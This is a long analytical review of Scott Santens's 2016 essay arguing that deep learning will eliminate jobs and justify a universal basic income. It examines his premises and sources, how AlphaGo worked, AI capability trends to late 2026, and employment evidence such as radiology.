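# Scott Santens's 2016 essay "Deep Learning Is Going to Teach Us All the Lesson of Our Lives ..."

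## The essay, its author and the steps of its argument

*Deep Learning Is Going to Teach Us All the Lesson of Our Lives* is an essay by Scott Santens, an American writer who campaigns for a universal basic income. He published it on the website Medium on 16 March 2016, days after AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Santens argues that machines can now learn, that jobs will therefore disappear, and that income must therefore be separated from work.

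A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Santens is one of a circle of UBI advocates, and the idea now has backers well outside it. Mureithi (2026) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants people to own a share of the productivity that AI generates, and that Elon Musk wants a government-funded "Universal High Income".

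### Two versions and their author

According to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), a shorter version, "Robots Will Take Your Job", appeared in the Boston Globe on 25 February 2016, and the Medium essay followed about three weeks later, after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol had ended. Santens announced the shorter version on his own site, in *Robots Will Take Your Jobs*, as his first article for the Globe and said it would appear in print on Sunday 28 February. That version followed a smaller news event, AlphaGo's five-to-none win over the European champion, Fan Hui.

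Santens changed more than the Go result between the two versions. A repost of what appears to be the Globe text, titled *Jobs - for machines, life - for people*, includes the sentence "New jobs are no longer created faster than technology destroys them." On Medium he wrote only that it "seems unwise" to assume new jobs will always appear because they have appeared before, which is much easier to defend. But he made his last line more certain. In the newspaper version the lesson of the century was "maybe" that jobs are for machines, while on Medium he dropped the "maybe" and wrote, "I offer it's that jobs are for machines, and life is for people."

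Santens became interested in basic income through automation in 2013. He told Nick Wentz in *AI, Automation, and the Urgent Case for Universal Basic Income* that a conversation on Reddit led him to "Manna", a science fiction novella by Marshall Brain that describes two futures, one on society's present course and one in which technology benefits everyone. He then read about the history of basic income and the trials of the 1970s. He studied psychology and physics, with an undergraduate focus on cognitive neuroscience, which probably explains why so much of the essay compares neural networks with brains. By the time the Medium version appeared, he also moderated Reddit's basic income forum, which had over 30,000 subscribers according to the author's note in Basic Income Today.

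Santens gets part of his income from supporters of the cause he argues for, who pledge money to him each month. The essay closes by thanking about sixty of them by name. He also supported basic income before AlphaGo had played anyone of note. The World Economic Forum's *The radical solution to robots taking our jobs* (2015) records him saying "we need it now", because of low pay, inequality and lost spending power. None of this counts against the argument, but the Go match gave him a new reason for a view he already held.

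### The terms

Deep learning means training a many-layered neural network on large amounts of data, so that it learns a task without hand-written rules. A neural network is software made of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain. The idea is decades old, but Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu, explained in strategy+business' *An Advocate of Deep Learning* that computers had since become fast enough to build very large networks, and that these networks keep improving as they take in more data. Older methods could not make use of so much data.

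In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Ng's standard example is a program that learns to predict whether an email is spam by training on messages already known to be spam or legitimate. In reinforcement learning, the program isn't given the right answers. It tries different actions, gets a reward that depends on the result, such as winning or losing a game, and learns what to do over many trials.

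Santens confuses supervised learning with reinforcement learning. His main illustration is a child who points at a table, says "chair" and hears from a parent that it is a table. He calls this reinforcement learning, but it is supervised learning because the parent supplies the correct label. AlphaGo's millions of games against itself are the better example of reinforcement learning. The mistake does little harm to his conclusion, but it hides a practical difference. Supervised learning needs labelled examples and reinforcement learning needs a clear score, and a job may provide neither.

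None of the essay's examples is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that first learns to predict text and then, through further training, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, the program that made LLMs famous, came out in November 2022. Santens told Wentz that the moment he had been describing for a decade had "arrived" with ChatGPT.

The remaining terms describe four types of work. Routine work follows set rules, while nonroutine work varies and calls for judgement or adaptation. Each can be cognitive (done mostly with the brain) or manual (done mostly with the body). An accounts clerk does routine cognitive work, an assembly-line worker does routine manual work, a lawyer does nonroutine cognitive work, and a home carer does nonroutine manual work.

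### The argument as premises and conclusion

Santens does not number his claims, but they separate cleanly enough:

1. Computers have held back routine jobs since 1990. All four types of work used to grow; then the two routine types stagnated, because people can write rules for work that does not change, and machines can follow them. This is a claim about economics.

2. Machines can now learn. They no longer need explicit instructions, only enough data and practice. This is a claim about technology.

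3. So nonroutine jobs are no longer safe either, "from hamburgers to healthcare". This is mostly about technology, though it has an economic claim inside it, namely that the machine will do the task more cheaply than a person.

4. Nobody should have to do a job under threat of destitution if a machine could do it instead. This is a claim about values.

5. Nobody can count on new jobs to replace the lost ones. This is economics again.

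Conclusion: income must stop depending on employment, and a universal basic income is the way to arrange that.

The steps follow Santens's order, except that he introduces basic income before premise 5. He connects the first three premises by comparing the economy to an aeroplane with four engines, one for each type of work. The two engines for routine work have already failed, and the plane still flies on the two for nonroutine work, which learning machines also threaten.

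The argument depends on premise 4 more than its place in the essay suggests, but Santens never argues for it. He only asks whether anyone should "be forced at the threat of destitution" to do a machine's job. A reader could accept every claim about technology and economics and still think that able adults should earn their income, in which case the natural remedy is public employment or paid retraining. And someone who accepts a stronger form of premise 4, that nobody should have to work under threat of destitution at all, has a case for basic income that doesn't depend on AI.

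Santens's second argument for the conclusion avoids the moral question. Most consumers rely on wages for their spending, so businesses lose customers when workers lose their jobs, and Santens warns that this leads to instability. This is a reason to get money to people by some means, but it doesn't by itself justify paying everybody the same amount without conditions. Santens spends only a few sentences defending that form of payment, arguing that a basic income would make it less risky to start a business and would need less bureaucracy.

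### The four researchers

Santens quotes four AI researchers to support the step from learning machines to basic income, and suggests that the public should listen when "those building the tools" give a warning. The researchers' fuller statements are more varied than his extracts.

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist and former president of the machine learning competition company Kaggle, comes closest to Santens's view. On a panel at Singularity University at the end of 2015, as Santens quotes him, Howard asked whether half of people should starve because they "literally can't add economic value", and called a universal basic income the smartest way to distribute the wealth. He had made a similar case in 2014, in the World Economic Forum's *The one question you don't want a machine to answer*. He wrote that the coming change would be permanent, unlike the dislocation of the industrial revolution,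 and that most humans might lose the ability to contribute any economic value. He was less committed to one remedy then, calling basic income "one possible path" and Milton Friedman's negative income tax, under which the state tops up low incomes, another.

Chris Eliasmith directs the Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience and led the development of Spaun, a large simulation of the brain. Santens quotes him from an interview with the website Futurism, in which Eliasmith suspected that more countries would have to follow Finland in exploring basic income guarantees. Santens replaced the middle of the quotation with an ellipsis. In the full text, Araya's *Chris Eliasmith Talks Reverse Engineering the Brain*, Eliasmith expected the effects to grow as machines became able to do "'mundane' jobs". This expectation fits premise 1 better than premise 3. His biggest worry was the gap between rich and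 poor. Elsewhere in the interview he described the problems deep learning could handle as "quite limited at the moment", giving sorting images and speech sounds as examples. A deep network made up less than a tenth of Spaun.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, appears only in the Medium version. In February 2016 he spoke at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016) gives his forecast that machines would be capable of almost any human job within 30 years. Santens quotes him as saying that "we need to rethink the very basic structure of our economic system" and may have to consider a basic income guarantee. The Independent's *Basic income may be needed to combat robot-induced unemployment* reports that Vardi said this to the Huffington Post, and that he first made it conditional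 on the breakdown of the assumption that the economy creates jobs for all who need them. Santens omits the condition, which makes Vardi sound surer than he was but doesn't reverse his meaning, since Vardi thought automation was likely to break that assumption.

Vardi was even less sure in *A World Without Work*, an interview for the engineering society ASME. Asked whether technology creates as many jobs as it removes, he answered that "no one really knows", and he described the basic income guarantee as "one proposal". He also disagreed with Santens about the purpose of jobs, saying that work provides meaning as well as a living and that taking it away would be a radical change for humanity. That view is hard to reconcile with Santens's closing line, which contrasts jobs with life.

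Ng is the best known of the four, and his support is the most qualified. He worked at Baidu and had founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning project. Santens quotes him from an onstage interview at the 2016 Deep Learning Summit, where Ng saw "a high chance that AI will create massive labor displacement" and said governments should seriously consider basic income. SiliconANGLE reports the same remark from a conference early that year, so the quotation seems accurate. But on 9 March, a week before the Medium essay, Ng told Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, that he doubted the United States was ready for a basic income and that paying people to study might work better. In his interview with strategy+business, after the same event, he said that new technology generally creates meaningful new roles and probably would this time too. He wanted an income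 for people who cannot find work, on condition that they keep learning.

Ng, whom the essay cites for support, thereby denies premise 5 and rejects the "unconditional" part of the conclusion. He has stayed near this position. In *AI Guru Andrew Ng on the Job Market of Tomorrow*, he backs a "conditional basic income". In October 2026, according to IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026), he said AI was unlikely to cause mass job losses and would create opportunities for workers who reskill.

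The testimony should count for a good deal on premise 2, since these people knew what the software could do and roughly where it was heading. Ng has also given the best reason for listening to them on employment. On a panel in about 2017, in Sinovation Ventures' *The Future of AI*, he described sitting with call centre operators to learn their work and seeing that his teams could write software to automate much of it. He argued that technologists see such signs before they show up in the employment figures. This seems right up to a point. An engineer in a call centre can tell which tasks a program could take over, but not whether cheaper service will bring in more customers, where the operators will go next, or how long any of it will take, and premise 5 depends on those things. The four also disagree on that premise. Howard expected permanent displacement, Vardi thought it likely but unsettled,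 Ng expected new roles, and Eliasmith did not address the point in his interview.

Their expertise gives them no special authority on premise 4, which is a moral claim. Santens also mentions Nobel prize-winning economists who agree "in increasing numbers", but he names none of them.

### Reception in 2016

Readers seem to have shared the essay more than they argued with it. Three sites passed it on without disputing any of its premises. BIEN summarised it for basic income supporters and repeated its main point, that automation now threatened highly skilled work as well as routine manual jobs. Basic Income Today, a site Santens has edited, republished it. The blog Mike Industries linked to it and quoted its opening sentence without comment.

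The nearest thing to a contemporary reply is Vardi's May 2016 article *Humans, machines, and the future of work*, though it is not about Santens. Vardi set out the opposing case by quoting the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who wrote that people have feared mass unemployment from machines since the start of the industrial age. Neoclassical economists predicted that workers would find other jobs, perhaps after a long adjustment, and Rogoff said they mostly did. Vardi answered that engines created no new work for horses, whose employment peaked in 1915. He added that in 2010 only 0.5% of the American labour force worked in industries that had not existed in 2000. The comparison with horses holds only if machines can outdo people at nearly everything, as engines outdid horses at pulling. Vardi conceded that machines still lacked human dexterity, awareness of their surroundings and the high-level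 thinking that many jobs require.

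## AlphaGo, language models and the claim that machines can learn any job

Santens bases his claim that machines can learn any job mainly on AlphaGo. How strongly the match supports this claim depends on what the program had learned and how.

### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player has about 250 possible moves each turn, against about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. Looking only four turns ahead means checking about 3.9 billion sequences in Go, compared with 1.5 million in chess. IBM's Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions, but no computer is fast enough to win at Go that way.

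DeepMind published its solution in the journal Nature in January 2016, and Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explained it for general readers the same week. It has four parts:

1. DeepMind trained a neural network, the policy network, on 30 million moves from games between human experts. The network saw a position and had to predict the expert's next move. It got 57% right, where the previous record was 44%. This is supervised learning, with the expert's move as the label.

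2. The policy network then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against versions of itself with winning as the reward. DeepMind wanted to beat the best players, and copying people would not have been enough.

3. DeepMind used games of self-play to train another network, the value network, to look at any position and estimate which player would win.

4. During a match, AlphaGo simulated many possible continuations before each move, using a method that programmers call Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network suggested promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the others. The value network judged the resulting positions, so the program did not need to search every line to the end of the game. AlphaGo then played the move that had done best in simulation.

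Suppose the policy network left only five moves to consider each turn. Looking four turns ahead would then mean checking 625 sequences instead of 3.9 billion.

AlphaGo's training took far more practice than any person gets. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) reports that it used 28.4 million positions from 160,000 human games, then another 30 million games of self-play. DeepMind repeated the self-play stage several times before the match in Seoul, for a total of 100 million games or more. Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000, so AlphaGo had at least 2,000 times his experience.

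In the second game against Lee, professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Self-play had evidently taken the program beyond the human games it started from. But even after 100 million games, AlphaGo's networks did not anticipate Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, and the program replied badly and lost.

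### Which of the essay's slips matter

Santens writes that AlphaGo studied "millions of professional games". The real figure was 160,000, and he may have confused games with moves, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

His account of how AlphaGo chose its moves has a more important gap, because it leaves out search. He describes a network that learns "to estimate what feels like the best move", which is a fair description of the policy network. Learning did contribute a great deal to AlphaGo's play, and Silver and Hassabis report that the policy network could beat the leading Go programs without any search. But those programs played only at amateur level, and the AlphaGo that beat professionals did search. To search, a program must know exactly what will follow from each possible move. The rules of Go specify this, but nobody has an equally exact simulator of a hospital ward or a building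 site.

The confusion over chairs matters more here than it first seemed. AlphaGo was first trained by supervised learning, which could only teach it to play like the experts it copied. It became better than people through reinforcement learning. By giving both methods one name, Santens makes it look as though a large number of examples is enough to surpass human ability at anything.

Santens lists among the achievements of "deep learning and big data" an AI that could see one unfamiliar letter and redraw it as a person would, but the system used neither. Built by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum in 2015, it represented each letter as a small probabilistic program for drawing it. It could work out such a program from a single example because its designers had built in knowledge of how people make letters out of strokes. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) report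 in *The Omniglot challenge* that human judges who tried to pick out the machine's drawings were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Deep learning did worse on the same letters. When asked to pick the matching letter from 20, the probabilistic system was wrong 3.3% of the time and people at most 4.5%. A simple deep network was wrong 13.5% of the time, and the best one of the time was wrong 8.0% of the time with extra training data. Santens's example therefore supports the broad claim that machines can learn, but counts against his explanation of how. It also points to a weakness of deep networks in 2016, which needed thousands of examples where a new employee needs only a handful.

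None of this refutes premise 2, since machines could plainly learn. It does make premise 3 look easier to reach than it was.

### From Go to jobs

Santens concludes that once machines can learn, "nothing humans do as a job is uniquely safe anymore". But Go suits machine learning unusually well. The rules never change, and both players can see the whole board. A computer can easily play millions of games, and every game ends with a clear winner.

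A home carer's job is unlike Go. The client's needs change from week to week, and the carer often can't see what is wrong. No one would let a robot learn to lift people through a million rounds of trial and error, because its mistakes would injure them. Success is also hard to score, since the client, the family and the agency may all want different things from the same visit. A programmer's job is much closer to Go, because a computer can run the code and check whether it works.

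AlphaGo's ability was also narrow within Go. Lake and colleagues pointed out that a skilled player can adapt to a bigger board, a board with holes in it, or a version in which the first capture wins. For many of these variants, people would have had to reprogram and retrain AlphaGo. The rules of most jobs change more often than the rules of Go.

DeepMind answered part of this objection fairly quickly. Its program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without human examples, and Hassabis says it could master any two-player game in which both sides see everything. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved the 50-year-old problem of predicting the shapes of proteins. That problem is much less like Go than chess is, but it still has right answers, and laboratories had already found many of them for the system to learn from.

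The inference from Go to work is best read as an argument about one barrier to automation. Premise 1 is that routine jobs suffered first because people can write rules for them. Nobody could write rules for a good move in Go, and strong players often explained their choices by feel, but AlphaGo learned to make those choices anyway. After March 2016 it was no longer safe to assume that machines couldn't do a job just because nobody could write down how to do it. Santens was right that an important barrier had fallen, but he wrote as if it were the only one. A job could still be out of reach because it offered no easy way to practice, had no clear measure of success, or required manual work.

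### "From linear to parabolic"

Santens also treats the match as evidence about the speed of progress. He calls it a "clear signal that we've gone from linear to parabolic", and in the next sentence he calls technological advances "visibly exponential". Parabolic and exponential growth are different things. A parabola grows with the square of time, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period:

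| Step | Parabolic (n²) | Exponential (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |

He probably just meant "very fast", as investors do when they say that a share price has gone parabolic. The bigger problem is that he had too little data. In the table, the curves are almost identical from step 2 to step 4, so even three good measurements would barely distinguish them, and Santens had one match. A match is also a poor measurement, because one side wins however small the difference in skill. A program that improves a little every month can lose to the champion for years and then start winning, which looks like a sudden leap to anyone who only reads the results. Experts had expected Go to take another ten years, so progress was faster than they thought, but that doesn't show what shape the curve has.

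Better evidence now comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures how long skilled people need for a large set of tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this length doubled a little less than twice a year for software work from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Cotra warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few very long tasks and the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

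So "exponential" was the right word, at least for software tasks. Santens guessed well, but the Go match could not have told him so.

### What language models changed

Santens expected many separate programs. He wrote of AI "limited to specific tasks" and of countless counterparts to Amelia, a call centre program, and Viv, a personal assistant. Instead, one kind of model came to do many kinds of cognitive work.

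In the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label examples the way a parent points out chairs to a child. The writing covers law, medicine, cooking and computer code, so a model that learns to predict it well picks up a lot about all of them. Later, developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing tasks.

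AlphaGo was trained in a similar order, first copying people and then practising for a reward. Hassabis writes that Google's latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combined language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search.

Many experts did not expect this. In 2016 Lake and colleagues wrote that machines lagged "strikingly" behind people in language. Some researchers hoped that huge datasets and far more computing power would be enough, but Lake and colleagues were "not sure" this was realistic. Santens understood the technology less well but had more faith in data, and he ended up closer to the truth.

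Reinforcement learning still works best where Go's conditions hold. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, such as choosing a new direction for research.

### Cognitive work in late 2026

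On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

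*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on the same day. Faisal reports that the best models could now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. They did much worse at work that called for judgement. METR had asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

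Ordinary office work seems to mix both kinds of task, and a model that can help settle the most famous question in mathematics can still fall short of an employer's standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. An institute that studies AI isn't a typical employer, but its result fits METR's.

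### Manual work in late 2026

Language models can now also control robots, which the essay did not foresee. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model, in September 2026. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) judged that it did astonishingly well after five attempts.

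The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran a more systematic test in November. It gave each model control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and light industrial tasks. A model got five practice attempts per task, could keep only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, according to the firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but together the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts and no laundry in the washing machine.

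Results on real robots are lower but rising fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. The success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, the Chinese outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model was the first to unfold a T-shirt, after earlier models had failed 143 times.

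Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that turns images and instructions into movements. A humanoid running it, with a companion model tracking the overall job, picked metal brackets out of bins on Mercedes-Benz production lines and sorted them in the right order, with a 96% success rate. The company did not disclose the number of trials or how long they took (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), so the figure is hard to compare with a worker's. A 4% failure rate could also be high for a production line. The same model closed a toolbox, which its predecessor never managed, in 93% of attempts, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52% (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

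### All four types of work

Santens foresaw "a world where machines can do all four types of jobs". Machines took on routine work first, both cognitive and manual, and much of it required no learning, only software and factory equipment that followed rules. Language models then began doing nonroutine cognitive work, starting with code and mathematics because a computer can check the result. They now do a large share of these tasks, and their main weakness is judgement. Nonroutine manual work is last. Robots can do some of it some of the time, but the Mercedes-Benz pilot, though impressive, involved sorting brackets in a fixed order, which is closer to routine work.

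The essay's phrase "from hamburgers to healthcare" doesn't suggest this order. Santens treats the two remaining engines of his aeroplane as facing the same threat at the same time, and a reader in 2016 could easily have assumed that machines would threaten the cook's job before the mathematician's.

The gap may not last long. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months on the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system built only for robots. If the recent pace holds, Playground expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot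 benchmark within a year. Three months is a short period on which to base a projection.

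## From machine ability to lost jobs: the forecasts and the evidence

Santens expected learning machines to cost people their jobs, and he thought the losses had begun long before AlphaGo.

### The four engines

Santens compares the economy to an aeroplane with two dead engines on the basis of one chart, which he credits to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The chart almost certainly comes from a post by the bank's economist Maximiliano Dvorkin, *Jobs Involving Routine Tasks Aren't Growing*, which Michigan Future (2016) discussed that January. It shows how many Americans have been employed in each type of work since the 1980s. The Fed, quoted in Ricochet's *Two Charts*, said that nonroutine employment had risen steadily for decades while routine employment was "mostly stagnant".

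Routine work had stopped adding jobs, but it still employed tens of millions of people. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell from 40.5% in 1979 to 31.2% in 2014, according to an article that Low (2017) reposted. But knowledge-work jobs more than doubled over about three decades, according to another article, reposted by Low (2016). The chart Santens uses to show computers "eating jobs" therefore also shows new jobs appearing faster than old ones disappeared, which nobody can count on, according to premise 5.

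The chart can't show why routine work stagnated. Santens blames computers, while Ricochet's writer also names offshoring. In *The end of routine work*, Wei quotes the economist Henry Siu, who studied the decline and blamed automation more than outsourcing because "it's hard to offshore a secretary". Cheremukhin (2014), in *Middle-Skill Jobs Lost in U.S. Labor Market Polarization*, found that the losses came mostly in the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09, and that the jobs did not return afterwards. Employers may have used each recession to cut jobs that software or foreign suppliers could already do. That would make computers a large part of the cause, but a count of jobs by type can't separate their effect from that of trade.

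The categories are also much broader than the rule-following work Santens has in mind. The Fed counts all construction, transport and repair jobs as routine manual work, and Dvorkin and Shell give electrical work as an example of a routine job in *Labor Market Polarization*. In 1990, nobody had written rules that let a machine rewire a house or drive a truck. Santens later warns that machine learning will eliminate millions of driving jobs, so one of the job categories he describes as dead engines still employed millions of people.

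### The forecasts in the essay

Santens's first forecast comes from *The Future of Jobs*, a World Economic Forum report of January 2016. The Forum asked executives at 371 large employers what they expected between 2015 and 2020, and from their answers estimated that 15 economies would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million. The estimated losses came from many kinds of disruption besides automation. The net loss of 5.1 million jobs was equal to less than 0.3% of the roughly 1.86 billion workers in these economies.

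The United States, one of the fifteen, showed no sign of a net loss. It had 143.2 million jobs at the end of 2015, according to Michigan Future, and about 152 million in February 2020, just before the pandemic. Many individual jobs may still have disappeared while the total rose. In its 2025 report the Forum expected 170 million new jobs and the loss of 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Surveys of employers are weak evidence, but anyone persuaded by the 2016 forecast of a net loss has at least as much reason to accept the 2025 forecast of a net gain.

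The "Oxford study" is *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. With help from machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then trained an algorithm on those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations, based on how much each required abilities such as dexterity, originality and social skill. About 47% of American employment was in occupations with a score above 70%. Frey and Osborne suggested that these jobs might be automatable within "a decade or two", but explicitly declined to predict how many would actually be automated. Santens nevertheless cited the study as a forecast of "the automation of about half of all existing jobs by 2033".

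Santens then adds that "even the White House" put the probability of losing a job to a machine at 83% for workers earning under $20 an hour and 31% for those earning up to $40. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers produced these figures by sorting Frey and Osborne's scores by wage, so they add only a breakdown by pay to the Oxford study, though they seem in his essay to be a second source. He also leaves out the council's third figure, 4% for occupations paying over $40, which fits badly with his claim that no job is safe.

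Santens reports that Amelia, the call-centre program, resolved one call in ten in its first week at one company and six in ten by the end of the second month. He adds that "it's been estimated" that Amelia could put 250 million people out of work, without saying who estimated it. Near the end of the essay he writes of AI that can shoulder "60% of our workload", apparently reusing the Amelia figure. But resolving 60% of calls may remove less than 60% of the work, because the calls a program can resolve may be shorter than the rest. Suppose that of 100 calls, 60 are simple and take 4 minutes each, while 40 are hard and take 12. Together they take 720 minutes, and a program that resolves every simple call saves 240 of those minutes, or a third.

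Amelia, which was supposed to be able to replace 250 million workers, had nothing like that effect. Its maker, IPsoft, renamed itself after the product, and SoundHound bought the company in 2024 for only $80 million. Samsung bought Viv, the personal assistant, in October 2016 and used its technology in Bixby. Online advertising, which Santens expected Viv to disrupt, kept growing. Aurora began regular driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025, but its fleet was very small, and the United States still had over two million heavy-truck drivers. Santens had set no date for his prediction about trucks, so the slow progress counts more against his sense of urgency than against the prediction itself.

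### Why a machine can do the task and the job can survive

These forecasts use what machines can do to predict what will happen to the people who do that work now. One problem is that most jobs are bundles of tasks, as Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* (discussed in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*). If software takes over one task, the worker may spend more time on the others. Another problem is that customers may buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper or faster.

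Santens came to accept much of this. In 2023 he wrote that "there is no 'end of work'", and in *A.I. Will Not Displace Everyone, Everywhere, All at Once* he explained the role of demand with the example of a call centre of 100 people. In the first version, AI cuts the average wait from 30 minutes to 3. Customers are happier, everyone keeps their job, and the company takes business from slower rivals and hires more people. In the second, the wait falls from 10 minutes to zero, and workers sit idle. Unless the company finds more customers, it might let 50 people go or not replace those who leave.

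Waiting times don't say how many workers a company needs, but productivity does. If each worker handles a fraction *p* more calls and the number of calls rises by a fraction *d*, a centre that needed 100 workers now needs 100 × (1 + *d*) / (1 + *p*). The number of jobs holds steady only if demand grows as fast as productivity:

| Productivity gain | Workers needed if calls don't increase | Increase in calls that keeps all 100 |
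|---|---|---|
| 14% | 88 | 14% |
| 25% | 80 | 25% |
| 100% | 50 | 100% |

The 14% is the average gain in a study Santens cites, in which a Fortune 500 company gave customer support agents a language model. The 25% comes from his example of an imaginary employer with a worker named Jim. It would take a doubling to make 50 people unnecessary.

In the optimistic scenario, the company grows partly by taking customers from call centres that haven't adopted AI "yet", a limitation Santens only half acknowledges. Once they all have it, they can't all gain market share, and total employment depends on whether people want more technical support than before. They might if support is pleasant to use, but most people call a helpline only when they need help. Santens thought it "entirely possible" that 120 million Americans would have jobs instead of 165 million. That would be an enormous loss, but almost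 three-quarters of the jobs would remain.

### Radiology

Radiology has been the standard test case for such forecasts since 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Fortune (2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists, and Chicago Booth Review reports that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

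Radiology has grown as a profession, and so has its pay. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that average income that year was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Fortune puts it higher, at $571,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

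According to Chicago Booth Review, Hinton was right about the technology but wrong about radiologists' jobs. That gives him a little too much credit on the technology. Software beat radiologists on many benchmark tests, but Works in Progress reports that its accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. One radiologist described a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Regulators also demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it.

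Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A Works in Progress article cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the article objected, reasonably, that the rest included meals, teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists never perform. The share is probably higher for a typical radiologist, perhaps over half, but that still leaves time spent on other duties.

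Growing demand for scans did at least as much to protect radiologists. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. By the formula above, a 98% gain would have made about half the staff on CT scans unnecessary if demand had not grown, but doctors ordered more scans. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Works in Progress reports no layoffs of radiologists.

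Radiology shows that a job can survive this kind of technology, but not that most jobs will. Few workers have a legally required licence or growing demand for their work, as radiologists do. Works in Progress contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. A moderator's job is much closer to a single task than a radiologist's, and a moderator's error rarely leads to a malpractice suit.

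### Employment since ChatGPT

Language models changed which workers seemed most at risk. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 working paper with authors from OpenAI, estimated each job's exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Santens quotes its main results. About 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% could see at least half affected. Exposure was highest for people with bachelor's degrees and lower for those who had only finished high school. This nearly reverses the White House figures, in which the best-paid occupations were safest. Exposure isn't a forecast of job loss, though, since a worker who writes reports twice as fast may write more of them.

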